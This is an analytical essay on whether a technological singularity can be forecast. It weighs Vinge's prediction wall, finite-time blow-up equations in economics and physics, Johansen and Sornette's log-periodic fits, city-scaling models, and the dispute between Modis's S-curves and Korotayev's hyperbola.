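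Two months before the formal discussion, a member of the Extropians, a futurists' mailing list, argued that only outcomes contrary to physical law could safely be excluded after a singularity. Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, replied that a forecast can improve without excluding anything if it gives more probability to the outcomes that turn out to happen. In another message, Hanson wrote that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. When a member could see no reasonable way to assign such probabilities, Hanson answered that most people can't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, although others can.

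Vinge gave up part of his claim under this pressure. He kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it and said he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, a superhuman mind might have a conscious part no deeper than a human's, served by extraordinarily good intuition, and we can imagine such a creature fairly well. He was still prepared to defend the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, which Hanson found hard to object to. This milder claim is much more plausible than the original, but it implies only that forecasting will get gradually harder, so forecasters could still do useful work.

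### Does the wall recede?

A contributor to the same mailing list remarked in *Re: The Singularity* that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, and people in 1898 couldn't predict 1998. If Vinge's wall is only this limit on foresight, it has always been about a century ahead, and no one has ever reached it.

The writer Kevin Kelly reached a similar conclusion from the shape of growth curves. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay from The Technium that he has since reposted, he observed that an exponential curve on an ordinary chart seems to rise sharply just before the right-hand edge, whatever year the chart ends. Extending the chart by ten years flattens that rise and produces a new one at the new edge. Kelly called the singularity "a traveling mirage". He is right about exponential growth, which has no special date, but his point doesn't apply to Vinge's argument, because Vinge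 put the wall at the creation of greater minds, an event that happens at one time or not at all.

Kelly's other point is a stronger objection to Vinge's wall. He argued that people can recognise a change of this kind only after it is over, because those living through it experience a series of small steps. If human minds improve along with the machines, each generation of forecasters might see about as far ahead as the last. Vinge granted in 1998 that someone who became more than human would see the singularity as a receding horizon of this kind. He still preferred the word "singularity" because he thought the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. The ordinary flexibility of the human mind had been enough to get past earlier horizons, but Vinge's wall does not recede for people who stay as they are.

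### Evidence for and against a wall

Hanson's exchange on the mailing list suggests a way to tell a wall from a receding horizon. He asked whether a forecast about 2098 would be any more accurate if made in 1998 than in 1898, and the other member answered that it essentially would not if 2098 came after the singularity. Forecasts normally improve as their date approaches. If there is a wall, forecasts of what lies beyond it should stay equally bad as the wall gets closer, and the period that people can forecast well should shrink by a year every year. If the horizon instead recedes, that period would stay the same length.

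Surprise alone is poor evidence. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *expected creative surprises* gives a way to measure whether forecasters were more surprised than they should have expected:

C = -log p(x₀) - H(p)

Here p(x₀) is the probability forecasters gave to what actually happened, and H(p) is the average surprise they should expect if their probabilities are right. With base-2 logarithms, forecasters who give one outcome 90 per cent and another 10 per cent should expect 0.47 bits of surprise. If the unlikely outcome occurs, they get 3.32 bits, an excess of 2.85. Forecasters who call four outcomes equally likely expect 2 bits and get exactly 2 whatever happens, so their excess is always zero. A high average excess therefore shows overconfidence, which forecasters can correct. It would be a sign of a wall if even the best forecasters, after correcting their overconfidence, could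 do no better than spread their probabilities evenly.

AI systems already produce results that people did not foresee. Strong chess programs also make unforeseen moves, but their opponents can still predict that they will lose. Unforeseen results would be evidence for a prediction wall if even people who knew the systems' goals could no longer forecast the consequences of those results.

The signs Vinge proposed mostly test whether superhuman minds are coming. If they were not, he expected hardware improvement to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. In 1998 he added that large software projects might keep failing, perhaps because the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If superhuman minds were coming, he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work, and the most powerful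 systems to become less like deterministic engineering and more like animals. He was right about the direction of the technology, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Someone could accept all of this and still agree with Hanson that the future will be no more than foggy.

Some researchers are already forecasting past the wall. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists problems that rapid AI progress might bring, such as a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, new kinds of weapons, the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space. It also allows for technologies that nobody has anticipated. If superhuman AI arrives and these are the problems people face, then Vinge's strong claim was wrong, but if the list proves no better than guesswork, that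 will be the first direct evidence for his claim.

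## The case that a singularity marks the limit of the model

Vinge's metaphor of a model that fails also applies to growth equations. An infinite result may show only where an equation stops working, not what will happen in the world. People who agree on this disagree about what to do with the equation. Some economists reject it, Sandberg would keep it for the years before it reaches infinity, and some physicists treat the date when it does as a forecast that a different growth law will take over.

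### Rejecting equations that reach infinity

Robert Solow, whose own model had long been the standard theory of economic growth, made the economists' objection while criticising newer models. In these, output is exactly proportional to capital, which can include skills and knowledge, so growth can continue for ever at a constant percentage rate. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, asked what happens if the returns to capital are slightly higher. Let output be Y = K^(1+h), where K is capital, and suppose that the country invests a fraction s of its output:

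dK/dt = sK^(1+h)

This is the feedback equation with r = 1 + h, and capital becomes infinite after (K/Y)/(sh) years. Solow chose h = 0.05, so that 20 per cent more capital yields just over 21 per cent more output, an effect he thought might be too small to detect. With that value, a country that invests a tenth of its output and starts with capital equal to one year's output reaches infinite output in 200 years. For that to take a million years, h would have to be 0.00001.

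Solow warned readers never to take a calculation of infinite growth literally. He used it to argue against the constant-returns model, which requires an exponent of exactly 1. He compared expecting that value to believing in the tooth fairy, because growth dies away if the exponent is slightly lower and explodes if it is slightly higher.

The economists Hakenes and Irmen (2005), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, turned the objection into a general test, which the journal *Economic Theory* published in 2007. They pointed out that a growth equation describes the past as well as the future. They call a path plausible if knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date and never falls to zero at a finite date in the past, but approaches zero as one looks back without end. They applied both conditions to

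dA/dt = gA^φ

where φ is the feedback exponent, called r earlier. For any φ other than 1, the solution is

A = [A₀^(1-φ) + (1-φ)gt]^(1/(1-φ))

If φ is above 1, knowledge, A, becomes infinite at some future date. If φ is below 1, the equation implies that A was zero at some past date. For example, if knowledge now grows by 2 per cent a year, it becomes infinite in 100 years with φ = 1.5 and was zero 100 years ago with φ = 0.5. With φ = 0.5, an economy with no knowledge could also stay that way for ever or take off at any moment, and the equation doesn't determine which. Only φ = 1, ordinary exponential growth, keeps knowledge finite at every future date and above zero at every past date.

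Adding population growth makes the test harder to pass. If the population grows exponentially, even φ = 1 fails, because going back in time, the population approaches zero while knowledge approaches a level above zero. Hakenes and Irmen write that "knowledge was around before man". A plausible path then requires φ below 1 and one exact starting level of knowledge. Hakenes and Irmen found much the same when they let population depend on income.

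The test is not a good argument against blow-up dates in particular, because it rules out an exponent of 0.5 as firmly as one of 1.5. Economists often use exponents below 1 to describe modern research without concluding that people knew nothing a century ago, because they take the starting level of knowledge as given by history. Hakenes and Irmen object that this tacitly assumes a different law applied until just before the starting date. That is true, but an economist who accepts a change of law at the start of the period has little reason to rule one out at the end.

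### Keeping the equation for part of the curve

Sandberg replied to Hakenes and Irmen that he saw no reason why a highly abstract model of a complicated process must hold for all time. A model with a finite-time singularity may accurately describe present and near-future growth, and a factor it omits may take over before growth becomes infinite. He would judge such a model mainly by how well it fits the past and present.

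Solow's own example shows how little the infinity can matter. If capital equals three years' output instead of one, the blow-up date is 600 years away, and the growth rate of capital rises only from 3.3 to 3.6 per cent over the next 50 years. An economist could use the equation for those 50 years without relying on its behaviour near the blow-up date.

The philosopher Toby Ord restated the argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). He added that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous amount of growth. He would count the model a success if it predicted that growth much better than equally simple curves did and explained why the growth was speeding up.

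Suppose, for example, that a quantity follows the r = 2 equation with 40 years to go, but has a ceiling at a thousand times its present level:

dA/dt = kA²(1 - A/K)

where K is now the ceiling. After 30 years, A has roughly quadrupled with or without the ceiling. After 39 years it has grown 35-fold, compared with 40-fold if there were no ceiling. It reaches half the ceiling, where its percentage growth rate peaks, about ten weeks after the original blow-up date. As with Solomonoff's equation, the blow-up date would be a good forecast of when growth turned.

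This accuracy depends on what stops the growth. Ord also considers limits on how fast a quantity can grow, which would leave its size unlimited. If nothing could grow by more than 50 per cent a year, the same hyperbola would become an exponential two years before the blow-up date, and growth would continue at 50 per cent a year through that date. The equation contains neither kind of limit, so a forecaster cannot use it to tell which to expect.

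### Singularities in gravity

Sandberg supported his reply with the example of gravity. Newton's and Einstein's theories both contain singularities, and physicists still use them. In Newton's theory, the attraction between two point masses grows without limit as they approach each other. If the Moon stopped in its orbit and fell, Newton's equations for two point masses would give it infinite speed after about 4.8 days. The surfaces of the Earth and the Moon would meet about nine minutes before that. The equations would be very accurate for almost the whole fall, and the time at which they give infinite speed would closely predict the time of a real collision.

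Einstein's theory of general relativity predicts a singularity at the centre of a black hole. A second apparent singularity, at the edge, disappeared when physicists used different coordinates. Physicists generally take the one at the centre as a sign that the theory is incomplete. They have no established theory to replace it there, so they know roughly where general relativity fails but not what happens instead.

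These examples justify keeping an equation that contains an infinity, but they are less help in interpreting a blow-up date taken from economic data. Physicists have tested the law of gravity on many other bodies and know how large the Earth and the Moon are, so they can name the factor the equation leaves out and calculate when it will matter. An economist usually infers the growth law from the same curve that produces the blow-up date, and has no measurement of the missing factor.

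### A date for a change of regime

Some physicists give the predicted date more significance. In *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) argue that a hyperbolic trend will end in a regime change, a shift to a different growth law, before it reaches infinity. They complain that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky dismissed hyperbolic growth because both men took the infinity literally. Their evidence came from six long records of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. They could reject exponential growth in all six, and a hyperbola fitted most of them better than Kurzweil's double exponential.

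*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) is the most detailed attempt to put a date on such a change. Johansen and Sornette treat a blow-up date as a critical point, like the temperature at which a material changes phase. One of their examples is a material under stress, in which small cracks form, grow and merge, giving off sounds faster and faster until the material breaks. They report that the combined sound of all the cracks predicts the break much better than a detailed study of individual cracks. They therefore used world totals instead of dividing the population by age and region, as demographers usually would.

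They took population estimates from the year 0 to 1998, estimates of world output over a similar period, and several stock indices, including a version of the Dow Jones index extended back to 1790. They began with a simple power law, p = a + b(t* - t)^z, which gave blow-up dates of 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P index. But they considered these dates unreliable, because the data fluctuated widely around the curve. They then added a wave:

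p = a + b(t* - t)^z + c(t* - t)^z cos(ω log(t* - t) + θ)

The wave depends on the logarithm of the time left until t*, so its cycles get shorter as t* approaches. With their value for ω of about 6.3, the time left shrinks by a factor of 2.7 from each peak to the next. If one peak comes 100 years before t*, the next two come about 37 and 14 years before it. Waves like this occur near singularities in several physical systems, including materials close to breaking.

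Adding the wave cut the typical error of the population fit to about a quarter of what it had been. The best fit put t* in 2056, although another solution gave 2079. To check the result, Johansen and Sornette refitted the curve after removing the earliest or latest points, or adding a new one. Seven of the eight versions agreed well enough for them to settle on 2052, plus or minus ten years. The exception was the version that ended in 1970, so a forecaster using the same method that year would have got a noticeably different answer.

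A more elaborate formula for the Dow gave 2053. In that fit, the index stays finite at t* and only its growth rate becomes infinite. Johansen and Sornette found the agreement between the dates from population and share prices remarkable, but it is less so given how they chose the fit. They discarded most of the candidates because their parameters fell outside ranges taken largely from earlier work on stock market crashes, and kept five.

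The Dow fit also gave forecasts that can now be checked. It put the index at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, which is fairly close for a forecast made two decades earlier. But it ended 2025 at about 48,000. To match the forecast, the index had to grow by about 15 per cent a year from 2019 to 2026, and it grew by only about 7 per cent a year between late 2021 and the end of 2025. The acceleration that was supposed to distinguish this curve from an ordinary exponential had not appeared. Johansen and Sornette had warned against trusting the curve close to the singularity, but in 2026 the singularity was still 27 years away.

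### How well can anyone fit the date?

Brée, Challet and Peirano, in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, explain why the blow-up date is so hard to estimate. Changing some combinations of the curve's parameters ruins the fit, while changing others hardly affects it. The date is among the parameters that matter least to the fit, so many different dates fit almost equally well, and a small change in the data can move the best-fitting date a long way.

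They tested this on 1,000 artificial price series, made by adding realistic noise to a curve of this type modelled on the Hong Kong stock market before its 1987 crash. Averaged over all the series, the estimated date converged on the true date about 60 trading days before the crash. For a single series, the standard deviation of the estimate was about half the time remaining, so a 95 per cent window covers every day from the forecast to twice the expected wait. Forecasters of real markets have only one series, and no guarantee that it follows the curve.

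Johansen and Sornette also had only a single history to work with. If the same proportion held for them, their uncertainty would be about 27 years instead of ten, and the 95 per cent window would run from 1998 to about 2106. The proportion may not carry over from daily share prices to centuries of population estimates, but their own method gives no better guide. Brée and colleagues point out that refitting a curve to shortened data always produces a range of dates, which need not match the real uncertainty.

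Fitting methods can be improved. Petrillo (2021), in *Verification and Validation of Log-Periodic Power Law Models*, rejected a procedure that removes an exponential trend before fitting the curve, but validated a different one. He also noted that earlier studies had mostly analysed earthquakes, glacier break-offs and crashes after they happened.

### Does an economy break like a material?

Changes in an economy can feed on themselves, as they can in a material under stress. The cracks in a material interact and merge, and people use inventions to make further inventions. But engineers can break hundreds of similar samples and compare the predicted time of failure with the actual one, whereas there is only one world economy. Nothing in a sample under a steady load can prevent its failure, but people can respond to a growing shortage by having fewer children, changing what they consume or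 finding a substitute.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They argued that real singularities are always rounded off. For example, the motion of a coin spinning to rest on a table speeds up towards a singularity until friction takes over and stops it abruptly. They argued that the slowdown in population growth likewise showed that humanity had already entered the transition. The slowdown began only about 80 years before the critical date, or 4 per cent of the period they studied.

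That percentage makes the miss look smaller than it is. A hyperbola's growth depends on how many times the time left before the singularity has halved, and between the year 0 and 1970 it had halved fewer than five times. The Moon in the earlier example would fall for almost five days before coming within nine minutes of its singularity, and the time left would have halved more than nine times by then. Friction can explain why a process departs from its curve, but unmeasured friction can explain a departure at any point.

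### Cities and the shrinking time between innovations

A model of city growth does better on this point because it includes both the limit and what happens there. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) compared cities of different sizes in the United States, Europe and China, and found that many totals follow Y = Y₀N^β, where Y is the total and N is the city's population. For new patents in the United States, β was 1.27, so a city twice as large produces about 2.4 times as many. β was 1.12 for total wages but only 0.77 for petrol stations, which means that larger cities have fewer petrol stations per person.

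They then supposed that a city spends its resources on maintaining the people it has and adding new ones. If maintaining a person costs R a year and adding one costs E, then

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β - (R/E)N

When β is below 1, maintenance eventually uses up all resources and growth levels off in an S-curve. When β equals 1, growth is exponential. When β is above 1 and the city is large enough to cover its maintenance, each new resident raises the resources available per person, and the population reaches infinity at a finite date. Bettencourt and colleagues took E/R to be about 20 years, roughly the time a person needs to become productive. With that value and β = 1.1, the population of a city of a million reaches infinity in about 50 years.

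Because resources are limited, they expect the city to run into trouble before it reaches the singularity. The same feedback then works in reverse. A city whose resources no longer cover its maintenance loses people, and a smaller city produces less per person, so it falls further behind. The minimum size for growth is (R/Y₀)^(1/(β-1)), which is very sensitive to scarcity when β is close to 1. At β = 1.1, a 10 per cent fall in Y₀ nearly triples the minimum, so a city that had been growing can fall below it and start to collapse.

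A major innovation can prevent this by changing the costs or the resources, which starts a new growth cycle with a later blow-up date. But the city is now larger, and the time available shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(β-1). At β = 1.1, a city of ten million has only about 40 years. Each innovation therefore has to come sooner than the last. Bettencourt and colleagues found a pattern like this in New York, where periods of accelerating growth became shorter as the city grew. The intervals fitted the formula with β at about 1.09.

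Innovation doesn't necessarily remove the infinity. If every cycle multiplies the population by ten, the 50 years become 40, then 32, then 25, and the infinite series adds up to about 243 years. The population is finite throughout each cycle, but the city would need infinitely many major innovations within those 243 years, so the rate of innovation would become infinite. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, state that the intervals have a finite sum only when β is above 2. That is right if each cycle adds the same number of people, but any β above 1 is enough if each cycle multiplies the population by the same factor.

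Wong and Bartlett apply the model to a whole civilisation connected by computer networks, which they treat as one global city. They expect it to collapse once it needs innovations faster than people can produce them, unless it gives up growth as a goal. They suggest that either outcome might explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. This goes well beyond the evidence, since they only conjecture that β is above 1 for a connected world. Even for cities, the values of β come mostly from comparing large and small cities at about the same time, and a single city may not follow the same curve as it grows.

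### What could refute the view?

If the predicted date t* passes without an infinity, this is consistent with the claim that the model had a limit. But it is only weak evidence for that claim, because any population or economy that follows a hyperbola has to leave it before t*. Nagy and colleagues are right that such a trend is unsustainable as soon as anyone detects it, but we cannot infer from this how much longer the trend will last.

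Sandberg's position is falsifiable if its defenders state in advance the period over which the model should hold. For example, they could say that a hyperbola should predict the next 20 years of output better than an exponential does. If the exponential does better, the hyperbola was the wrong model for those years too, and its defenders can't rescue it by moving the limit to an earlier date. Choosing the test beforehand also helps with a bias Sandberg points out, that people who expect a singularity are more likely to try fitting curves that contain one.

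Anyone who forecasts a regime change also has to specify what would count as one. The blogger mattrunchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, praises Sornette's model of financial bubbles for committing to a range of dates, but the range is of little use if forecasters can choose the event afterwards. For example, a study of the S&P 500 reported that all five bubbles it identified came before well-known crashes. Brée and colleagues defined a crash as a fall of more than 15 per cent within 12 weeks and found 12 in the same period, only two of which were among the study's five.

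Johansen and Sornette's forecast for humanity is looser still. Its window runs from 2042 to 2062, but they also count the slowdown since 1970 as the start of the transition. The outcomes they consider include a severe recession, a balance with nature, a society that values knowledge above wealth, and the settlement of other planets. It is hard to think of a history of the twenty-first century that would prove them wrong. The city model is easier to disprove, because it predicts how the time between innovations should shrink as a city grows. If a city's growth kept accelerating while those intervals became longer, researchers could conclude that the model was wrong about that city before any predicted blow-up date.

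## Modis's case that the curve is an S-curve

Sandberg and Ord would keep a growth equation for the years before it breaks down, but Modis thinks forecasters chose the wrong equation. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) wrote, "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves."

Modis bases his case on the logistic equation, in which growth depends on both the amount already achieved and the amount still to come. In exponential growth, it depends only on the amount already achieved. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, Modis applied the logistic law even to explosions, which also begin, peak and die away.

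The method has had successes, such as Modis's forecast of AIDS deaths in the United States. When they were rising exponentially and some forecasters expected a catastrophe, he fitted an S-curve to the figures up to 1988. Its ceiling was 2.3 per cent of all deaths, and the share levelled off close to that in the mid-1990s. The method failed, though, in his 2012 forecast that US economic growth would slow progressively from 2013. Output grew by about 2.4 per cent a year over the next decade, compared with 1.8 per cent in the decade before. The law implies that there is a ceiling but gives no way to find it, so anyone near the start of the curve has to estimate it by other means.

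### The knee of the curve

Modis's estimate starts from what Kurzweil called the knee, the stage at which exponential growth begins to look explosive. A true exponential has no knee, because it grows at the same percentage rate everywhere. Kelly called the apparent bend a "traveling mirage". Modis plotted the same exponential on four charts, and the bend moved from time 70 to time 7 as he enlarged the vertical scale.

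An S-curve does have fixed reference points, its midpoint and its ceiling. If growth that looks exponential is really the lower part of an S-curve, Modis reasoned, then the knee must lie at some fraction of the ceiling. Suppose that the process has reached a fraction p of its ceiling. The exponential that matched its early growth is now higher than the S-curve by a factor of 1/(1 - p), which gives these figures:

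| How far the exponential is above the S-curve | Share of the ceiling reached | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 101-fold |
| 5% | 4.8% | 21-fold |
| 15% | 13% | 7.7-fold |
| 50% | 33% | 3-fold |
| 100% | 50% | 2-fold |

Modis thinks most people would notice a 15 per cent difference between an exponential and an S-curve, so growth that still looks exponential has reached at most about 13 per cent of its ceiling. For the lower limit of the knee, he uses an analogy with infant mortality. A rabbit can kill a tree seedling that is less than a tenth of its full height, and he argues that a process at less than a tenth of its ceiling is also too small to have a serious effect on society. This puts the knee between 10 and 13 per cent of the ceiling. Modis concludes in *There Will Be No Singularity* that any trend now approaching its knee can grow by a further factor of only 7 to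 10.

The 13 per cent limit shows only that at least a sevenfold increase remains, which wouldn't reassure anyone worried about runaway growth. The claim that at most a tenfold increase remains depends entirely on the seedling, and one of Modis's examples doesn't fit it. Cars had replaced almost all horses in American personal transport by the early 1930s, when cumulative US oil production was about 7 per cent of the ceiling he fitted.

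Modis has also changed his estimates. In 2006 he put the knee between 3 and 28 per cent of the ceiling and allowed for growth of up to a hundredfold beyond it. The 3 per cent came from Moore's law and assumed that chips had five doublings left. By 2012 he was assuming three, which raised the figure to 12.5 per cent. Three doublings would have taken Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 from 3.1 billion transistors to about 25 billion, but Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023. Computing per dollar, the measure Kurzweil prefers, has exceeded the eightfold limit by far more. It grew about 500-fold between 2011 and 2023 at the 16-month doubling time Kurzweil reports.

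A forecaster can also choose where to put the knee. In 2006 Modis assumed for the sake of argument that supercomputers would follow their exponential trend until 2045, and he put the knee there. His rule then limits growth only after the date Kurzweil predicted for the Singularity.

### Thirteen lists of turning points

Modis's second argument comes from history. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected 13 lists of turning points since the Big Bang, with 302 dates. The lists included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, lists from a museum and an encyclopaedia, one from the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and one by Modis himself. The dates fell into clusters, which he reduced to 28 milestones. The last three were modern physics, the car and the aeroplane (about 1900); nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor (about 1950); and the Internet and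 the human genome (about 1995).

To get a quantity from these dates, he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 were about equally important, since each was among the greatest events on record. It follows that

ΔC = I/ΔT

where ΔC is the complexity a milestone adds, ΔT is the number of years until the next one, and I is the same for all of them. A milestone followed by a gap of 50 years therefore adds 20 times as much complexity as one followed by a gap of 1,000. Nothing else about the event enters the calculation, so "complexity" here is another name for how closely milestones follow one another.

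Modis plotted ΔC against milestone number, because on a calendar scale all of human history would be squeezed into the very end of the axis, and he fitted two curves. On the first, an exponential, each gap between milestones is about 0.47 times as long as the one before. The gaps after 1995 would be 13.4, 6.3, 3 and 1.4 years, and so on, with infinitely many fitting into about 25 years. An exponential in milestone number is therefore a hyperbola in calendar time, and this one reaches infinity in about 2020. The second curve is bell-shaped, like the growth rate of a logistic, and peaks at milestone 27.89, or about 1990. On this curve, the gap after the Internet would be 38 years, the shortest on the curve, and the next three would be 45, 69 and 124 years.

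Modis preferred the bell curve partly because he considered the alternative absurd. It also fitted better, with a "confidence level" of 70 per cent against 30. Each figure is the chance of a mismatch at least as large as the one he found if that curve were right, not the chance that the curve is right, and 30 per cent is an ordinary result for a correct curve. The difference between the two fits would still favour the bell curve quite strongly if the error bars were reliable. But the milestones of the past hundred years, which matter most in choosing between the curves, came from too few lists for their error to be measured, so Modis gave them the average error of the other milestones.

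### Kurzweil's chart and the missing milestones

Kurzweil plotted the same milestones in the first chapter of his 2005 book. He put the time before the present on one axis and the time to the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points fell close to a straight line sloping down towards the present. He took this as evidence that evolution and technology form a single accelerating process.

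In his 2006 review, Modis objected that the data were weaker than Kurzweil's chart suggested. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates. Boyer's list had no dates, so Modis had supplied them himself. Modis's own list drew heavily on the others, and one set was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil had also added the average of 13 of the lists as another list, and then claimed 15 independent sources. These complaints are fair, but most apply equally to Modis's bell curve.

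In the review's second forecast, Modis calculated that if the world was at the knee, as Kurzweil believed, the midpoint of the S-curve was still four milestones away. Milestones would keep arriving faster until about 2020, then slow down. This forecast put the next milestone in about 2008, while the fitted bell curve put it in 2033. Modis said the two estimates agreed well, given how crude the methods were.

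In an update to his 2002 paper, Modis (2020) noted that the exponential had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which had appeared. The bell curve implied one in about 2033, which he thought might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He saw the missing milestones as confirmation that the concept of a singularity was unnecessary. Their absence rules out his exponential, which should have reached infinity by now, but it also rules out the later-peaking S-curve from his 2006 review, which predicted the same early milestones. It is therefore evidence about when the pace slackened, but it cannot show that growth must follow an S-curve.

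Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone dated 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast and 28 years after the Internet. The exponential had predicted a gap of 13.4 years and the bell curve 38, so the bell curve came closer. But 38 years was supposed to be the shortest gap ever. On his revised dates the two previous gaps were 46 years each, so the only new observation since 2002 shows milestones arriving faster.

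Modis refitted the bell curve to 14 human milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire, and the peak now comes at about milestone 13.7. The same interpolation dated the peak to 1990 in the first paper and dates it to about 2015 in this one. The peak has therefore moved about 25 years in the 23 years between the papers, staying close to the present as the singularity does in Kelly's essay.

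Modis has also changed his view of AI. In a 2023 preprint he expected it to add somewhat less complexity than the Internet, but in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) he expects it to add very slightly more. Because he measures a milestone's complexity as the inverse of the gap before the next one, this is a claim about when the next milestone will come. The Internet's gap was 28 years. The latest fit gives AI a gap of about 27.5 years, which puts the next milestone at around 2050. Modis suggests that it will be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, with diminishing returns from then on.

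The slowdown is therefore still a forecast. A milestone of similar importance well before 2050 would contradict it, but people would have to agree that one had occurred. The AI systems of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023, and Modis's method has no rule for deciding whether the later advances are part of the 2023 milestone or count as a new one.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev noticed that Kurzweil had drawn a hyperbola and called it an exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took Modis's milestones as Kurzweil had used them and replaced each time to the next event with its inverse, the number of milestones per year. The best fit was

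y = 2.054/(2029 - t)

with an R² of 0.9989, where 1 would be a perfect fit. According to this formula, each milestone arrives after roughly half the time remaining until 2029. The rate was one per thousand years in AD 29 and one per century in 1829.

Korotayev repeated the exercise with a list by the physicist Alexander Panov. Panov had compiled it at about the same time as Modis compiled his, using 30 mostly Russian sources, none of which Modis had used. Panov's list has 20 turning points and for long stretches only loosely resembles Modis's, but the curve fitted it just as closely and gave a blow-up date of 2027. Korotayev had strong doubts about both lists because he disagreed with many of the descriptions, choices and dates, but he started to take them seriously when he saw how well the two curves agreed.

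Korotayev doesn't expect the pace of change to follow the hyperbola to infinity. World population followed a similar curve until the early 1970s and then slowed, decades before the date when that curve would have become infinite, and he thinks the general pace of change has left its hyperbola in the same way. He therefore interprets 2029 as the sign of an inflection, after which the pace will fall in the long term. His conclusion is close to Modis's, but his evidence comes from population and economic data, because the milestone fit contains no slowdown. Taken literally, the fit implies that milestones should have followed the Internet in about 2012, 2020 and 2024.

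The agreement between 2027 and 2029 also makes the date look more certain than it is, since Panov's own calculation from a slightly longer version of his list gave 2004. A near-perfect R² is easier to get than it seems. For example, a list of events 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago gives an exact hyperbola with a blow-up date of today, because each gap is nine-tenths of the time between the earlier event and the present. Any list evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of years ago will do the same, whether the events really happened in that pattern or the compiler chose events that fit it.

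When the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's chart to the present, the line seemed to reach a singularity immediately. Kelly raised a related objection in his Technium essay, arguing that Benjamin Franklin would have found a singularity in 1800 by the same method. But Korotayev's formula gives gaps of about 110 years between milestones in 1800, so a chart made then from the same list would have levelled off near 110 years instead of falling to zero. Kelly is right only if Franklin would have chosen different milestones, with more from his own century.

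### Memory and selection

In 2012, Modis himself admitted that the crowding of milestones could be explained by people remembering recent events better than distant ones, and that there might be no acceleration at all. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either.

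In 2025 Modis answered his own objection by arguing that the most important milestones are likely to be remembered, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six most recent ones, from the Renaissance onwards. People are unlikely to have forgotten such important events in so short a time.

This deals with forgetting, but not with how compilers group events. In the 2002 list, a single milestone covers the first vertebrates, land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over roughly 200 million years. The discovery of DNA's structure and the sequencing of the human genome belong to separate milestones 45 years apart. A historian in the distant future might well group both with the steam engine as part of one scientific revolution.

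Modis's way of combining the lists may have worsened the bias towards recent events. He sorted the 302 dates into time bins that widen by a constant factor going back from the present, chosen so that each caught one cluster. With one milestone per bin, the gaps between milestones widen in the same way, and this logarithmic spacing gives a hyperbola. Modis justified the bins by pointing to clusters he had already seen on ordinary charts. Panov got a similar result from a list he compiled separately, which is some evidence that the bins are not the whole explanation, but he was also looking back from about 2000. For the 2025 paper, Modis added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited, but a chatbot trained largely on recent writing is unlikely to correct the bias.

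If memory bias were the whole explanation, lists from different periods should have different blow-up dates, each close to when the list was compiled. The American historian Henry Adams made a calculation of this kind in 1909. Korotayev reports that one version gave 1921, which fits memory bias, and another gave 2025, which is close to the modern dates.

### Stacked S-curves

In a reply printed with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil accepted that each method follows an S-curve, but repeated his argument that a new method takes over from each old one, so calculations per second per dollar keep growing. He dismissed Modis's examples of economic output, car accidents and AIDS as irrelevant because they aren't information technologies. François Meyer and Jacques Vallée had argued in *The Dynamics of Long-Term Growth* (1975) that successive S-curves can add up to continuing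 acceleration.

A series of S-curves can grow without limit or level off, depending on how long each curve takes and how much it multiplies the quantity. If each curve takes 20 years and multiplies the quantity by ten, long-run growth is exponential. If each still multiplies it by ten, but the first takes 20 years, the second 10, the third 5 and so on, the quantity becomes infinite after 40 years, even though every curve levels off. If each takes 20 years but the multiples shrink, from 10 to 3.2 to 1.8 and so on, the quantity never exceeds 100 times its starting value.

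Modis expects the last of these. He argues that the series as a whole follows a larger S-curve, and that the length of each step shows how far along that curve the series is, because steps last longest in the middle and are shorter towards both ends. In his example, Microsoft Windows, XP had gone longest without a successor, and the next two versions each lasted a little over half as long. He concluded that Windows was between 69 and 80 per cent exhausted and would reach its end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10, released in 2015, went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP.

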